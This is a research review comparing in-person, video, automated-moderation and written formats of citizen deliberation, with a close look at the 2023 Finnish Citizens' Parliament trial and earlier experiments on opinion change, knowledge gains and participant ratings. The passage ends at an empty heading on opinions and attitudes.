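# Online and in-person, live and asynchronous deliberation: effects on opinions, knowledge and reasoning

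## What the formats are and how their effects are measured

Deliberation is organized discussion in which people receive balanced information and exchange reasons before giving their judgment. Political scientists use it to find out what a public would think if it had studied a question, such as how to punish burglars or where to get electricity. An ordinary opinion poll cannot show this, because it records what Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues (2022), in *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll*, call "top of the head" reactions. They trace the word "deliberation" to "weighing": participants weigh the arguments for and against each policy and then say what they prefer. Researchers call the result a considered opinion. For a long time, organizers usually collected considered opinions by bringing a few hundred people to a hotel for a weekend. Many groups now meet on video calls moderated by a person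 or by software, and others write to each other over days or weeks. Organizers describe the opinions from all these formats as considered, but the opinions may differ by format. A person who came to favor shorter prison sentences after two days in a hotel might not have done so on a video call.

Cost is a practical reason to compare online with in-person deliberation. In-person events can require people to travel, arrange child care and miss work (Minozzi, Kennedy and Esterling, 2025), and organizers pay for the venue, rooms, meals and moderator training. Online events avoid most of these costs, though organizers still have to pay for recruitment and coordination. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, add that a national event in a country like the United States may have to cover several topics in one weekend to justify the expense,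 while a two-hour online session can address a single narrow question. They developed Stanford University's deliberation platform, and their chapter is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They report that they have not managed to reproduce online the interactions between strangers at coffee breaks and shared meals. They also note that attendance is less reliable when accepting an invitation takes so little commitment, and that some people have no quiet room at home or struggle with the technology.

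Cost also matters for a newer use of deliberation. Researchers who want to know whether an AI model's answers to moral or political questions fit human values need human answers to compare them with. A reflective reference is a set of judgments that people make after receiving information and exchanging reasons, which researchers then use to score a model's answers. It would need to cover many questions and several populations, and to be updated as circumstances changed. This is hardly feasible if researchers have to pay for a hotel weekend for every few topics. Video calls or written exchanges might make it feasible, provided that people reach the same judgments that way as they would in person. Whether researchers should use deliberated judgments as a standard for models at all is a separate question.

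### Four features of a format

A deliberation's format is the combination of its place, medium, timing and kind of moderator. *Online Deliberation Design* (Davies and Chandler, 2011) treats these as choices that a designer can make more or less separately.

- **Place.** Participants sit in one room or take part from a distance.
- **Medium.** They speak, speak on video, or write.
- **Timing.** In a synchronous deliberation they talk at the same time. In an asynchronous one they post and reply at times of their own choosing.
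- **Moderator.** A person runs the discussion, or software does, or nobody.

People often confuse these features, and "online" covers many different formats. A text chat is written but synchronous, a voice message is spoken but asynchronous, and a phone message that the recipient may answer at once or tomorrow falls somewhere in between. Timing also affects who can take part, since a live discussion needs everyone free at the same hour and an asynchronous one needs people who will keep coming back to it. "Moderated" is also imprecise. Davies and Chandler reproduce a list of eleven roles for a moderator, from greeting newcomers to deleting messages without explanation. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) reports that heavier moderation lowered participants' ratings of how fair the procedure was.

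### The Deliberative Poll

The best-known in-person format is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin conceived in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers have held more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first, held in Manchester in April 1994 on the subject of crime.

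Interviewers questioned a random sample of 869 British voters about crime policy. At the end of each interview they invited the person to an event in Manchester, offering £50, a paid weekend in a good hotel and the chance to question politicians. In the following weeks the organizers sent out a booklet that laid out the main proposals and the arguments for and against them. The organizers randomly divided the 301 people who came into small groups, each with a trained moderator. On Saturday the participants spent three and a half hours in these groups, three hours questioning panels of experts, and another hour back in the groups. On Sunday they questioned members of parliament from the three main parties for two hours and met in their groups for a final hour. They then filled in the same questionnaire on crime policy that they had completed before the event.

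Participants in a Deliberative Poll are not asked to reach agreement. Under the guidelines summarized by Gelauff and colleagues, moderators may not express opinions, call for a show of hands, add outside information or correct false statements. Their job is to get everyone talking and make sure that both sides of an argument come up. Because the role is so limited, it is comparatively easy to automate.

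### The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform

Automated moderation is software that runs the speaking queue, time limits, prompts and agenda in place of a human moderator. Fishkin's colleague Alice Siu explained in Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) that it is used because training thousands of human moderators would be too hard. The Stanford platform, a website for video discussion, can run any number of small groups at once. It hosted more than 30,000 people between 2018 and 2025, usually in rooms of 8 to 15.

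In a room of ten, the participants watch a short explanation of the buttons, introduce themselves, and hear a recorded introduction to the first proposal, while a panel on the screen lists arguments for and against it. All microphones are off. Anyone who wants to talk presses a button, and if nobody else is speaking, their microphone opens, their picture grows and a clock counts down from 45 seconds. Others who press the button join a queue that everyone can see. A speaker who wants to continue goes to the back of the queue. A participant can interrupt for 15 seconds to raise something urgent, such as a sound problem.

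The software prompts people who stay silent. If nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, it prompts everyone in the room. If one participant has said nothing for some time, typically three minutes, it sends them a private message, which may mention an argument from the list that the group has neglected. A human moderator at an in-person event could hardly do this without singling the person out in front of the others.

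The group largely decides when to change the subject. Any participant can propose moving on, and the software then polls the others privately. The motion passes if more than half of those who respond agree and there are at least two votes in favour, so two votes are enough in a room of ten if only three people respond. If a proposal is allotted ten minutes, the software suggests moving on after nine minutes and again after ten, and ends the discussion after twelve. The last item gets no extra time. Many sessions end with 15 minutes in which the group writes and ranks questions and chooses two for a panel of experts, as in a Deliberative Poll.

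The software checks for uncivil language by transcribing speech as it happens, comparing it with a list of words and scoring it for toxicity. If it flags a remark, it asks the other participants for their view and passes the result to a human supervisor, who can silence the speaker for a while or remove them. In the version that Stanford HAI described in 2020, a majority of the listeners was enough to cut a speaker off for a few minutes. "Without a human moderator" therefore means that no person leads the conversation, though a person still supervises it. Goel, one of the developers, told Stanford HAI that the software cannot read body language or sense undercurrents in the room.

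Gelauff and colleagues report that from February 2025 to February 2026 a fault kept the platform's prompts to silent members from appearing, although the logs recorded them as shown. Deliberations in those months, such as one in Nepal in May 2025, had a more passive moderator than the description suggests, which matters when comparing their results with those from other dates.

### What researchers measure

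Most studies ask first how far opinions moved. Net opinion change is the difference between a group's average answer before and after deliberation. Gross opinion change is the average size of the individual changes, whatever their direction. The two can come apart completely. Suppose six people rate a proposal to close a city centre to cars, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour):

| Participant | Before | After | Change |
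|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| E | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| F | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **net 0, gross 2.3** |

Everyone has changed sides or moved to the middle, but the average has not changed. A group in which nobody changed their mind would also show a net change of zero.

Individual changes of opinion can largely cancel out in the average. In Manchester, the average answer on whether death is the right penalty for some crimes went from 3.80 to 3.79 on a five-point scale, yet 42 per cent of participants gave a different answer the second time. Luskin and colleagues report this share as gross change, though the average size of the change is a common alternative. On whether to send more offenders to prison, by contrast, the average fell from 3.68 to 3.19. Of the 52 items in the survey, 35 showed a statistically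 significant net change.

Whether net or individual change matters more depends on the purpose. Han, Fishkin and Luskin's *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* gives priority to net change, because individual changes that cancel out don't affect the results of polls and elections. But Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* argues that a view held after hearing good information and opposing arguments is a considered one, whether or not it has changed.

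Gross change can include movement that deliberation did not cause, because many people have such weakly formed opinions on policy that they answer the same question differently a few months later without having deliberated. Researchers can estimate this movement, along with the effect of events in the news, by giving the same surveys to a control group of comparable people who do not deliberate. The Manchester poll had no randomly assigned control group, so the weekend may not have caused all of the change measured in its participants over those weeks.

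Knowledge gain is the rise in the share of factual questions answered correctly. The Manchester questionnaire had eight true-or-false statements. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer or "don't know" scored 0. One statement was that Britain had a larger prison population than any other country in Western Europe, which was true at the time, and the share who knew this rose by more than 30 percentage points. A group's starting level limits how much it can gain, and the people who came to Manchester already knew somewhat more than those who stayed at home. If one format attracts better-informed people, it may show a smaller gain for that reason alone.

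Justification quality is a coder's rating of how well a speaker supports a claim with reasons. A coder reading a transcript would rate "prison doesn't work" lower than the same claim with an explanation of why people reoffend after release. This rating describes the discussion itself, whereas opinion and knowledge scores come from surveys outside it. It is also harder to standardize. Davies and Chandler found in 2011 that researchers had not settled on a common measure of deliberative quality. Language models can now produce such ratings soon after an event, but Gelauff and colleagues call their own model's estimates "somewhat noisy".

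### Why the formats might differ, or might not

One of two rival expectations is that distance and writing weaken deliberation. People who are not in the same room miss facial expressions, tone and gestures, and they may feel less involved. Davies and Chandler connect this to media richness theory, which predicts that people need a medium that allows quick feedback and plenty of expression when a question is ambiguous and they have to work out a shared understanding of it. Political questions are usually like this. On this view, meeting in person should produce more change and better mutual understanding than a video call, and a video call more than an exchange of written posts.

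The other expectation is that slower, plainer media help. Writers can choose their words with care, and readers can go back over an argument, look something up and reply the next day. A live speaker has to watch the others and answer under time pressure. Rich media carry so many signals at once that they can distract from what a person is saying.

The second argument is mostly about timing, so it implies little advantage for a video call over a meeting in person, since a participant with a 45-second limit has no more time to think in one than in the other. The two expectations conflict most for written exchange over several days, which removes the most social cues and gives the most time. If both mechanisms are at work, they could offset each other, and a study would then find no difference between writing and meeting even though the two affect people differently.

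### What a comparison can show

A finding of "no significant difference" between two formats does not show that they have the same effect. The data are consistent with no difference, but they may also be consistent with a large one. Davies and Chandler describe an experiment by Min (2007) that randomly assigned people to deliberate face to face or by text chat. The difference in opinion change was not statistically significant, even though opinions in the two formats moved in opposite directions.

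To show that two formats are equivalent, researchers must first set an equivalence margin, the largest difference between the formats that they would consider too small to matter. They must do this before they see the data. They then calculate a confidence interval, usually a 90 per cent one, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The result shows equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

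Small studies rarely pass. Suppose the margin is 0.2 points on a five-point scale, each format has 100 participants, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two average changes is

1.2 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.17,

and the 90 per cent interval reaches 1.645 × 0.17 ≈ 0.28 points to either side of the observed difference. Even if the two formats produced exactly the same average change, the study could not rule out a true difference of 0.28, which is more than the margin allows. With 1,000 people in each format the interval shrinks to about 0.09 on either side, and the same result would establish equivalence. This calculation treats participants as independent of each other. They are not, because members of a group influence one another, so real studies need more people than this. The reverse can also happen: a very large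 study may find a statistically significant difference of 0.05 points that is too small for anyone to care about.

Another problem is that each format combines many features. Luskin and colleagues call the Deliberative Poll "one grand treatment", meaning everything between the first questionnaire and the last: anticipation of the event, the booklet, the group discussions, the panels, and conversations in corridors and bars. Such a weekend differs from a session on the Stanford platform in its place, medium, moderator, length and shared dinners. If opinions move less on the platform, the cause may be the software or the lack of dinners. Randomly assigning people to the two formats makes the groups comparable, but it can't show which of these five differences caused the result.

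The remedy is to vary fewer things at a time. A randomized trial in Finland, for example, added a video call with a human moderator to the usual comparison between an in-person meeting and the automated platform, so the effect of the moderator can be examined separately from that of the place. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized evaluations, describes a Deliberative Poll that isolated the effect of discussion at the event. All participants came to the same event to discuss an airport and the sharing of tax revenue, but each group was randomly assigned which topic to discuss first. After the first session, each half of the participants had discussed only one topic and could serve as the control group for the other. The discussion changed opinions beyond any effect of what people had picked up beforehand.

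A comparison of the two packages is enough for an organizer choosing between a hotel weekend and the Stanford platform, each as it stands, but not for one deciding whether to pay for a human moderator on the video call.

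## A randomized trial of three formats in Finland

In November 2023, researchers in Finland randomly assigned 671 people to deliberate in a hotel, on a video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform, where software ran the discussion. The event, called the Citizens' Parliament, followed the model of the Deliberative Poll. James Fishkin and Alice Siu worked on it with political scientists from Åbo Akademi University and Tampere University. Because assignment was random and everyone received the same briefing and heard the same experts, the results are better evidence about format than a comparison of separate events would be.

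The organizers chose four Finnish citizens' initiatives as topics. The initiatives were to run a trial of supervised rooms where people can inject drugs, legalize cannabis, adjust fuel tax to keep prices moderate, and abolish a tax on diesel vehicles. Since 2012, a citizens' initiative that collects 50,000 signatures has gone to parliament, which debates it and decides. In *Kansalaisparlamentti*, a set of slides from before the event, Grönlund (2023) suggested that parliament could consult a panel of citizens about such initiatives, and planned for about 200 participants in person and 400 online.

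### Recruitment and procedure

Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, the final report on the event, describe how they found the participants. In September 2023 they wrote to a random sample of 30,000 people, which they had tilted somewhat towards the young and the less educated because these groups are harder to recruit. About 8 per cent, or 2,333 people, volunteered. The organizers sorted the volunteers by gender, age, education, language and electoral district and drew participants at random from each category. A further lottery assigned them to the three formats:

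- **In person, human moderator:** 200 people, in a hotel in Helsinki.
- **Video, human moderator:** 234 people, on Zoom.
- **Video, automated moderation:** 237 people, on the Stanford platform.

Each participant attended one of two weekends, in a small group of about ten. They received a booklet with facts and arguments on both sides a week beforehand, and watched a video summary before the discussions. The small groups wrote questions for three panels, each with one expert meant to be neutral, one supporter and one opponent. The two fuel initiatives shared a panel. All participants received 200 euros, and the organizers also paid for in-person participants' travel, hotel rooms and meals.

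More than 20 moderators worked both in the hotel and on Zoom, so differences in moderator skill are unlikely to explain a difference between the two. The organizers trained them in four sessions and told them to step in only if the conversation dried up or someone dominated, stayed silent or was disrespectful. The Stanford platform used software to moderate. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023) say in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* that this software can mirror the moderation practices of a Deliberative Poll. The fault that hid the platform's prompts to silent members occurred more than a year after the Finnish event.

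Participants at the hotel met in person, but they also travelled there and shared meals, unlike those on Zoom. The Stanford platform group used different meeting software from the Zoom group and also had a different kind of moderator. The trial had no in-person group with automated moderation, so it can't show whether automated moderation would work better or worse in person than online.

### How far opinions moved

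Participants filled in three questionnaires before the discussions and one afterwards. For each initiative they rated a statement from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). Jäske (2024), a member of the research team, reported the averages for each format in slides from January 2024. The changes and the last row are calculated from her figures.

| Statement | In person, human moderator | Video, human moderator | Video, automated moderation |
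|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of drug consumption rooms | 5.7 → 6.7 (+1.0) | 5.4 → 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.5 → 6.2 (+0.7) |
| Legalize cannabis, with age limits | 4.1 → 5.6 (+1.5) | 4.0 → 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 → 5.4 (+1.3) |
| Keep fuel prices moderate | 7.0 → 5.2 (−1.8) | 7.3 → 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.5 → 7.1 (−0.4) |
| Abolish the diesel tax | 6.0 → 4.2 (−1.8) | 6.2 → 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.2 → 5.5 (−0.7) |
| **Average size of the shift** | **1.5** | **1.0** | **0.8** |

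In all three formats, participants became more favourable to both drug initiatives and less favourable to both fuel initiatives. Those who met in the hotel moved furthest on every statement. The automated video groups moved more than the Zoom groups on drugs but much less on fuel, so their lower overall average comes entirely from the fuel questions.

Jäske notes that drugs were easier to discuss, while fuel taxation was technical and therefore difficult. A human moderator, even one who is not allowed to explain the material, may be more useful when a group is struggling with it. This is a guess, because there were only two topics, and they also differed in how many people had a personal stake in them and in where opinion started.

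After deliberating, the in-person groups leaned against abolishing the diesel tax (4.2), the Zoom groups were exactly at the midpoint (5.0), and the automated groups leaned in favour (5.5). Anyone using such averages as a standard for an AI model would get a different standard from each format. On fuel prices, the automated groups still clearly agreed with the statement (7.1), whereas the in-person groups had moved down almost to the midpoint.

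The organizers combined the results from all three formats when they reported the participants' considered opinions to the Finnish parliament. Grönlund and Herne presented the results on fuel to its finance committee in February 2024. The final report gives a combined average of 6.1 for the statement on fuel prices and concludes that a majority supported the initiative. If everyone had met in the hotel, the average might have been close to 5, and the report would have had little basis for that conclusion. Even an average above 5 does not prove majority support, since a minority with strong views can pull it up.

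All these figures describe net change. The organizers have not published gross change for each format, so as many people may have changed their minds under automated moderation as in the hotel, with shifts in opposite directions cancelling out.

### How much could be chance

Neither Jäske's slides nor the final report tests whether the formats differed in opinion change, and neither gives the standard deviations needed for such a test. A rough calculation is possible with assumed values. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the variation in these changes lies between small groups, whose members influence one another. In groups of ten, this increases the variance of an average by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The standard error of the difference between the in-person and automated formats is then

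2.5 × √(1.45 × (1/200 + 1/237)) ≈ 0.29,

and the 95 per cent interval reaches about 0.57 points to either side of the observed difference. The figure for the other two pairs of formats is almost the same. The observed differences in the size of the shift were:

| Statement | In person minus human-moderated video | In person minus automated | Human-moderated video minus automated |
|---|---|---|---|
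| Drug consumption rooms | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Cannabis | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Fuel prices | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Diesel tax | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

On these assumptions, chance is a poor explanation for the gaps between the in-person and automated groups on fuel. The gap of 1.4 points is nearly five standard errors wide, which is too large to dismiss as the one result that often looks significant by luck in a table of twelve comparisons. Under the less favourable assumptions of a standard deviation of 3 points and 15 per cent of the variation between groups, the interval extends 0.87 points to either side. The gaps of 1.4 and 1.1 points would exceed that even if rounding in the published averages had inflated each by the maximum of 0.2. On drugs, the in-person and automated groups were close enough for chance to explain the difference.

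The evidence that people's opinions shifted more at the hotel than on Zoom is weaker. The gaps on the four statements are between 0.4 and 0.6, about as large as the uncertainty in each. However, all four are in the same direction, and their average is less noisy than any one of them. If we again make an assumption, that a participant's shifts on any two statements have a correlation of 0.3, the uncertainty in the average gap is about 0.4, while the observed average gap is 0.5. Under the less favourable assumptions, the uncertainty would be 0.6, and chance could explain the whole difference.

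These calculations can't replace an analysis of the individual answers, which could also adjust for each person's starting answer. On fuel prices, for example, the automated groups began half a point higher than the in-person groups and ended 1.9 points higher. Random assignment can easily produce a starting gap of that size, but that gap accounts for part of the final difference.

### The organizers' conclusion

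In the conference abstract *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues hypothesized that neither opinion change nor knowledge change would differ between the formats. In January 2024 Jäske wrote that opinions appeared to change most in person, but added that the statistical analysis was unfinished. She also wrote that support for moderating fuel prices fell except in the automated groups. In a later abstract, also titled *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Grönlund and Herne report "slight differences" in the degree of change and conclude that "the mode of deliberation did not affect the outcomes of deliberations".

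This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the averages in the slides unless "outcomes" means the direction of change, which was the same in all three formats for all four statements. Grönlund and Herne also report that opinions became less polarized in every format, though they give no figures. But direction is a weak test of whether formats are interchangeable. On fuel prices, opinions moved more than four times as far in the in-person groups as in the automated groups.

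The team may have based its conclusion on different measures. Besides the four statements, the questionnaires contained sets of related statements rated from 1 to 4, which the researchers averaged into an index for each topic. Grönlund and colleagues consider the fuel index more reliable than the individual statements. Across all participants, the index fell from 3.39 to 3.21, or 6 per cent of the length of the scale, compared with 12 per cent for each of the two fuel statements. A smaller overall change leaves less room for differences between the formats. Neither of these conference abstracts states which measure its conclusion is based on.

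The indexes are worth taking seriously because some of the individual statements were poorly worded. The one on fuel prices was that prices should be moderate so that people are free to travel in the way that suits them best. It did not mention a tax cut, and few people would object to it before knowing what the initiative proposed. Support may therefore have fallen partly because participants learned what the statement stood for. The diesel statement combined two proposals, abolishing one tax and turning a tax subsidy into support for biofuels, so a participant who liked only one of them had no good answer. Everyone answered the same questions, so poor wording doesn't explain why the formats differed, but it makes the difference harder to interpret.

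The abstracts include no test statistics or equivalence margin, and no test statistics appear to be public elsewhere. Herne presented the comparison at a seminar announced by INVEST (2024), a research centre in Turku, and *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* (2025) was still being presented as a talk in Barcelona in December 2025. The comparison does not seem to have appeared in a journal. In *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, Backström, Grönlund and colleagues refer to an earlier paper that found similar opinion change, depolarization and learning in all three formats.

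Even if that paper found no significant differences, the trial is too small to show equivalence within a narrow margin. Under the first set of assumptions above, the 90 per cent interval for the difference between the in-person and automated formats extends almost 0.48 points either side of the estimate. The two formats would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 points only if their average changes were almost identical. With a margin of 1 point, they would pass on the two drug statements. But participants as a whole moved by only 0.7 to 1.2 points, so two formats would count as equivalent even if one had almost no effect.

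### Knowledge

Participants answered eight multiple-choice questions before and after, four on drugs and four on fuel taxes and emissions. The share of correct answers rose by a similar amount in each format:

| Format | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, human moderator | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Video, human moderator | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Video, automated moderation | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

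The largest difference in gains, 0.06, is about half a question out of eight. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.22, again an assumed value, and vary between small groups as above, the 95 per cent interval for this difference is about ±0.05. The automated groups may have learned slightly less than the Zoom groups, but the evidence is weak. The in-person groups changed their opinions most but did not learn most, so a larger gain in factual knowledge cannot explain their larger shift in opinion.

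The final report's results for each question, which are not broken down by format, suggest that learning differed so little between formats because much of it came from the booklet. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 29 percentage points on the six questions whose answers were in the booklet, and by 13 points on the other two. For instance, the share who knew that medical cannabis had been legal in Finland since 2008 rose from 31 to 85 per cent, while the share who could define the "effort-sharing sector", a climate policy term missing from the booklet, rose from 10 to 25 per cent.

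Much of the knowledge gain could therefore have come from reading the booklet, which was the same for everyone. The test is good evidence that participants in all formats had studied the material, but it is a poor measure of what they learned from each other. A test of whether they could state the other side's arguments would have been more sensitive to the format. The final report also mistakenly describes 55 per cent as the share of participants who got every question right. The results for the individual questions show that it is the average share of correct answers.

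### How participants rated the discussions

The clearest published differences between the formats are in participants' ratings. Grönlund and colleagues report that 95 per cent of in-person participants were very or fairly satisfied with the event, compared with 93 per cent on Zoom and 83 per cent on the Stanford platform, which used automated moderation. The difference between formats is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The gap between in-person and Zoom participants was much wider in the share who were very satisfied, which was 70 per cent in person, 46 per cent on Zoom and 39 per cent on the Stanford platform.

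Participants also rated the discussions in their small groups. Jäske reports that those under automated moderation gave the lowest ratings for

- being heard,
- daring to say what they really thought,
- having an important role in the discussion,
- the even-handedness of the moderation, and
- how well other participants gave reasons for their opinions.

The low score for even-handedness is surprising, since software that gives everyone the same time and the same queue might seem fairer than a person. Participants may have judged the software by whether it restrained talkative members or drew in quiet ones, which Jäske says human moderators had to work at. She found smaller differences between Zoom and the hotel, though the analysis was again unfinished.

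These ratings were still high, averaging 9.1 out of 10 for being listened to and 8.0 for others giving reasons, and Grönlund and colleagues describe them as very positive in every format. The researchers take the results, including those from the automated groups, as a sign that parliament could consult citizens at a reasonable cost. In Lovio's news item *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, Herne calls automated discussion a viable method and "considerably less expensive".

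Grönlund goes further in the same news item, saying that the type of environment does not seem to have much effect on opinions or on participants' experience of the discussions. The final report contradicts him about the experience. Its Swedish summary says that the format affected how constructive and respectful the discussion was, and that in-person participants gained more understanding of other people's perspectives.

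Participants' ratings are limited evidence about the quality of reasoning. Participants knew which format they were in, and two days in a hotel with meals and company may have led them to rate everything else more generously. The question about reasons measured their impressions of the other speakers rather than the quality of justifications, which a coder would need to rate. Members of an automated group could have given just as many reasons while feeling less engaged.

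### Dropout, volunteers and the missing control group

The final report describes no control group, so part of the change in every format may have come from the news, from answering the same questions repeatedly, or from reading the booklet alone. These influences matter less when comparing the formats, because they should have affected all three about equally. Differences in who dropped out could still bias the comparison. The organizers accepted more than 600 people because they expected cancellations, but the report does not give the number who withdrew from each format. If people who drive a lot and live far from Helsinki were less willing to travel there, the in-person groups would have ended up with fewer supporters of cheap fuel, and those groups did start with slightly lower support for it. Jäske writes that few people failed to turn up, which limits how much dropout could have affected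 the results.

The participants resembled the Finnish population in gender, language and region, but they were younger. People aged 18 to 34 made up 39 per cent of participants and 24 per cent of the population. On the diesel tax, average support fell from 5.9 to 4.5 among participants under 35, but only from 6.1 to 6.0 among those over 64. Weighting the age groups to match the population would raise the combined average after deliberation from 4.9 to about 5.2, moving it from below the midpoint to above it. The participants were also volunteers from the 8 per cent who responded, and they were unusually willing to spend a weekend discussing tax. Matching them to the population on age or education cannot correct for that. Such people may cope better than others with an automated moderator, or they may expect more from the discussion and be more easily disappointed.

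## Other experiments that compared in-person and online groups

Two earlier experiments randomly assigned people to deliberate in person or online, but neither tested video calls like those in the Finnish trial of 2023. In one, students who used text chat knew about as much afterwards as students who met in person. In the other, groups that used live audio learned no more than people who only read the briefing. Opinions moved little in either experiment. A third study, also from Finland, held the same deliberation first in person and later online.

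### How the researchers set them up

For *Online vs. Face-to-Face Deliberation*, Min (2007) recruited 81 students from communication courses at a large university in the American Midwest, who received extra credit. Min randomly assigned 27 of them to talk in a conference room, 24 to use text chat, and 30 to a control group that only answered the survey. The discussions, in groups of seven to ten, lasted 90 minutes and were about whether to let students carry concealed handguns on campus.

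The chat participants sat in one large computer lab, facing different ways so that they could not see each other, and wrote under their real names. All six groups read arguments for and against the proposal, and the same person moderated every session. The two formats differed little except that some groups typed and others talked, so the cause of any difference in results is easier to identify than in the Finnish trial. However, the experiment did not include people taking part from home.

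Some students failed to turn up or changed their schedule at the last minute, which may have upset the random assignment. Min offers a test as evidence that the assignment worked anyway. Reshuffling the students' scores among the three conditions 100,000 times rarely produced differences as large as the real ones. This is evidence that the conditions led to different outcomes, but not that the students in them were comparable to begin with.

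The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded a much larger trial, the Community Forum, which Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, describe. Between August and November 2012, 961 people from four areas of the United States discussed whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Another 377 people, the control group, only read the briefing. The trial compared four methods:

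| Method | Time | Medium | Experts | Recruits who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief in-person (Brief Citizens' Deliberation) | 2 hours, one session | In person | None | 75% |
| Long in-person (Citizens' Panel) | 20 hours over 2.5 days | In person | Seven, live | 74% |
| Mixed (Community Deliberation) | 6 hours: two sessions a week apart, about an hour online in between | In person and written forum | Two, on the forum | 68% |
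| Audio (Online Deliberative Polling) | 5 hours: four weekly sessions | Live audio | Three, recorded answers | 68% |
| Reading only (control group) | 1 hour at home | Written | None | 91% |

The long in-person groups had 24 to 30 members and the others about 12. The methods also differed in how firmly facilitators led the discussion. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide* told the people running the audio sessions to ensure equal participation. But Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015), who analysed the transcripts in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face*, describe those sessions as having only "minimal student facilitation", whereas the in-person groups had active facilitators.

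Assignment was only partly random. Carman and colleagues first chose at random who would deliberate and who would only read. They then randomly assigned each deliberator to one of the methods that person was willing and able to attend. Each person had to accept at least two of the four methods, and only a third of participants would have accepted all four. The people who spent 20 hours on a panel may therefore have had more free time, or more interest in the subject, than those in the audio groups. The researchers also placed some late recruits directly in the control group, and used weights to correct for its different mix of income, insurance and ethnicity. In their article, they test each method against the control group but not against the other methods.

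The earlier Finnish study used random assignment but was not an experiment on format. Citizens met in Turku for a day to discuss whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. The archive record *Kansalaiskeskustelu ydinvoimasta 2006* gives the date as 18 November 2006. The organizers had surveyed and invited a random sample of adults. *The challenge of deliberative democracy online* (Grönlund, Strandberg and Himmelroos, 2009) reports that participants received impartial information, questioned a panel of experts and talked in 12 randomly assigned groups of about a dozen people. Half of the groups reached a decision by secret ballot, according to *Deliberation and civic virtue* (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2010). The organizers later repeated the event online.

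A lottery thus decided who sat with whom in Turku, but not who met in person and who met online. Grönlund, Strandberg and Himmelroos compared participants' knowledge and opinions about energy policy and found similar outcomes at the two events. But the events had different volunteers, so the outcomes could be similar even if the format mattered. An online event might, for example, attract people who learn quickly from a screen, or lose its less motivated members before the final survey. News about energy between the events could also have hidden a difference or created one.

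### Knowledge

Min tested knowledge only after the discussions, with seven multiple-choice questions. The in-person students averaged 5.70 correct answers and the chat students 5.83, compared with 3.90 in the control group. Because Min assigned students to the groups at random, the control group's score is a reasonable estimate of what the others would have known without taking part.

However, the control group had not read the information materials. Reading them could account for much or all of the gap of nearly two questions. It could also explain why the online and in-person groups scored alike, since both had read the materials just before they began. Min replies that reading is an integral part of deliberation. That is a fair reason to count it when judging the process as a whole, but we still don't know whether the students learned anything from each other in either medium.

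Everyone in the Community Forum, including the control group, received the briefing, so the researchers could estimate what deliberation added. The final column below shows how much more each method's participants improved than the control group, after adjusting for starting scores, age, education and other characteristics. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Rise (points) | Effect beyond reading (points) |
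|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 39.8% | 47.9% | 8.1 | n/a |
| Brief in-person | 39.6% | 52.2% | 12.6 | 4* |
| Long in-person | 36.1% | 53.3% | 17.2 | 7* |
| Mixed | 39.3% | 50.9% | 11.6 | 3 |
| Audio | 36.6% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 0 |

The audio groups improved by 2.7 points more than the control group, but they also started about 3 points lower, and people with low scores tend to improve more when they retake a test. After adjustment, the advantage disappeared. The brief in-person groups learned more than the audio groups, with two hours of discussion rather than five.

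This result counts against the audio groups, but not decisively. The estimate of zero has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as much as 4 points in either direction. A rough calculation from the published standard errors also gives a margin of about 4 points for the gap between the audio and brief in-person groups, so that gap is borderline. Distance is only one possible cause, because the audio groups also had lighter facilitation and their sessions stretched over three weeks, during which participants may have forgotten some of what they had read.

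The long in-person panels did best, but they had four times as many hours as the audio groups and seven experts in the room. There were also only four of these panels, so one unusually good discussion would have raised the average for the whole method. The published standard errors don't account for this.

Carman and colleagues also report a combined effect of deliberation on knowledge of 0.14, which equals the sum of the effects of the four methods (0.04, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.00). The combined effects on attitudes also match the sums of the separate effects, apart from rounding. The 0.14 cannot mean that deliberation raised scores by 14 percentage points, because the deliberators' scores rose by only 12.3 points in all, including what they learned from the briefing. The average effect of a method was about 3.5 points, or a quarter of a question out of seven. Scores rose by more than twice that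 after reading alone.

### Opinions and attitudes

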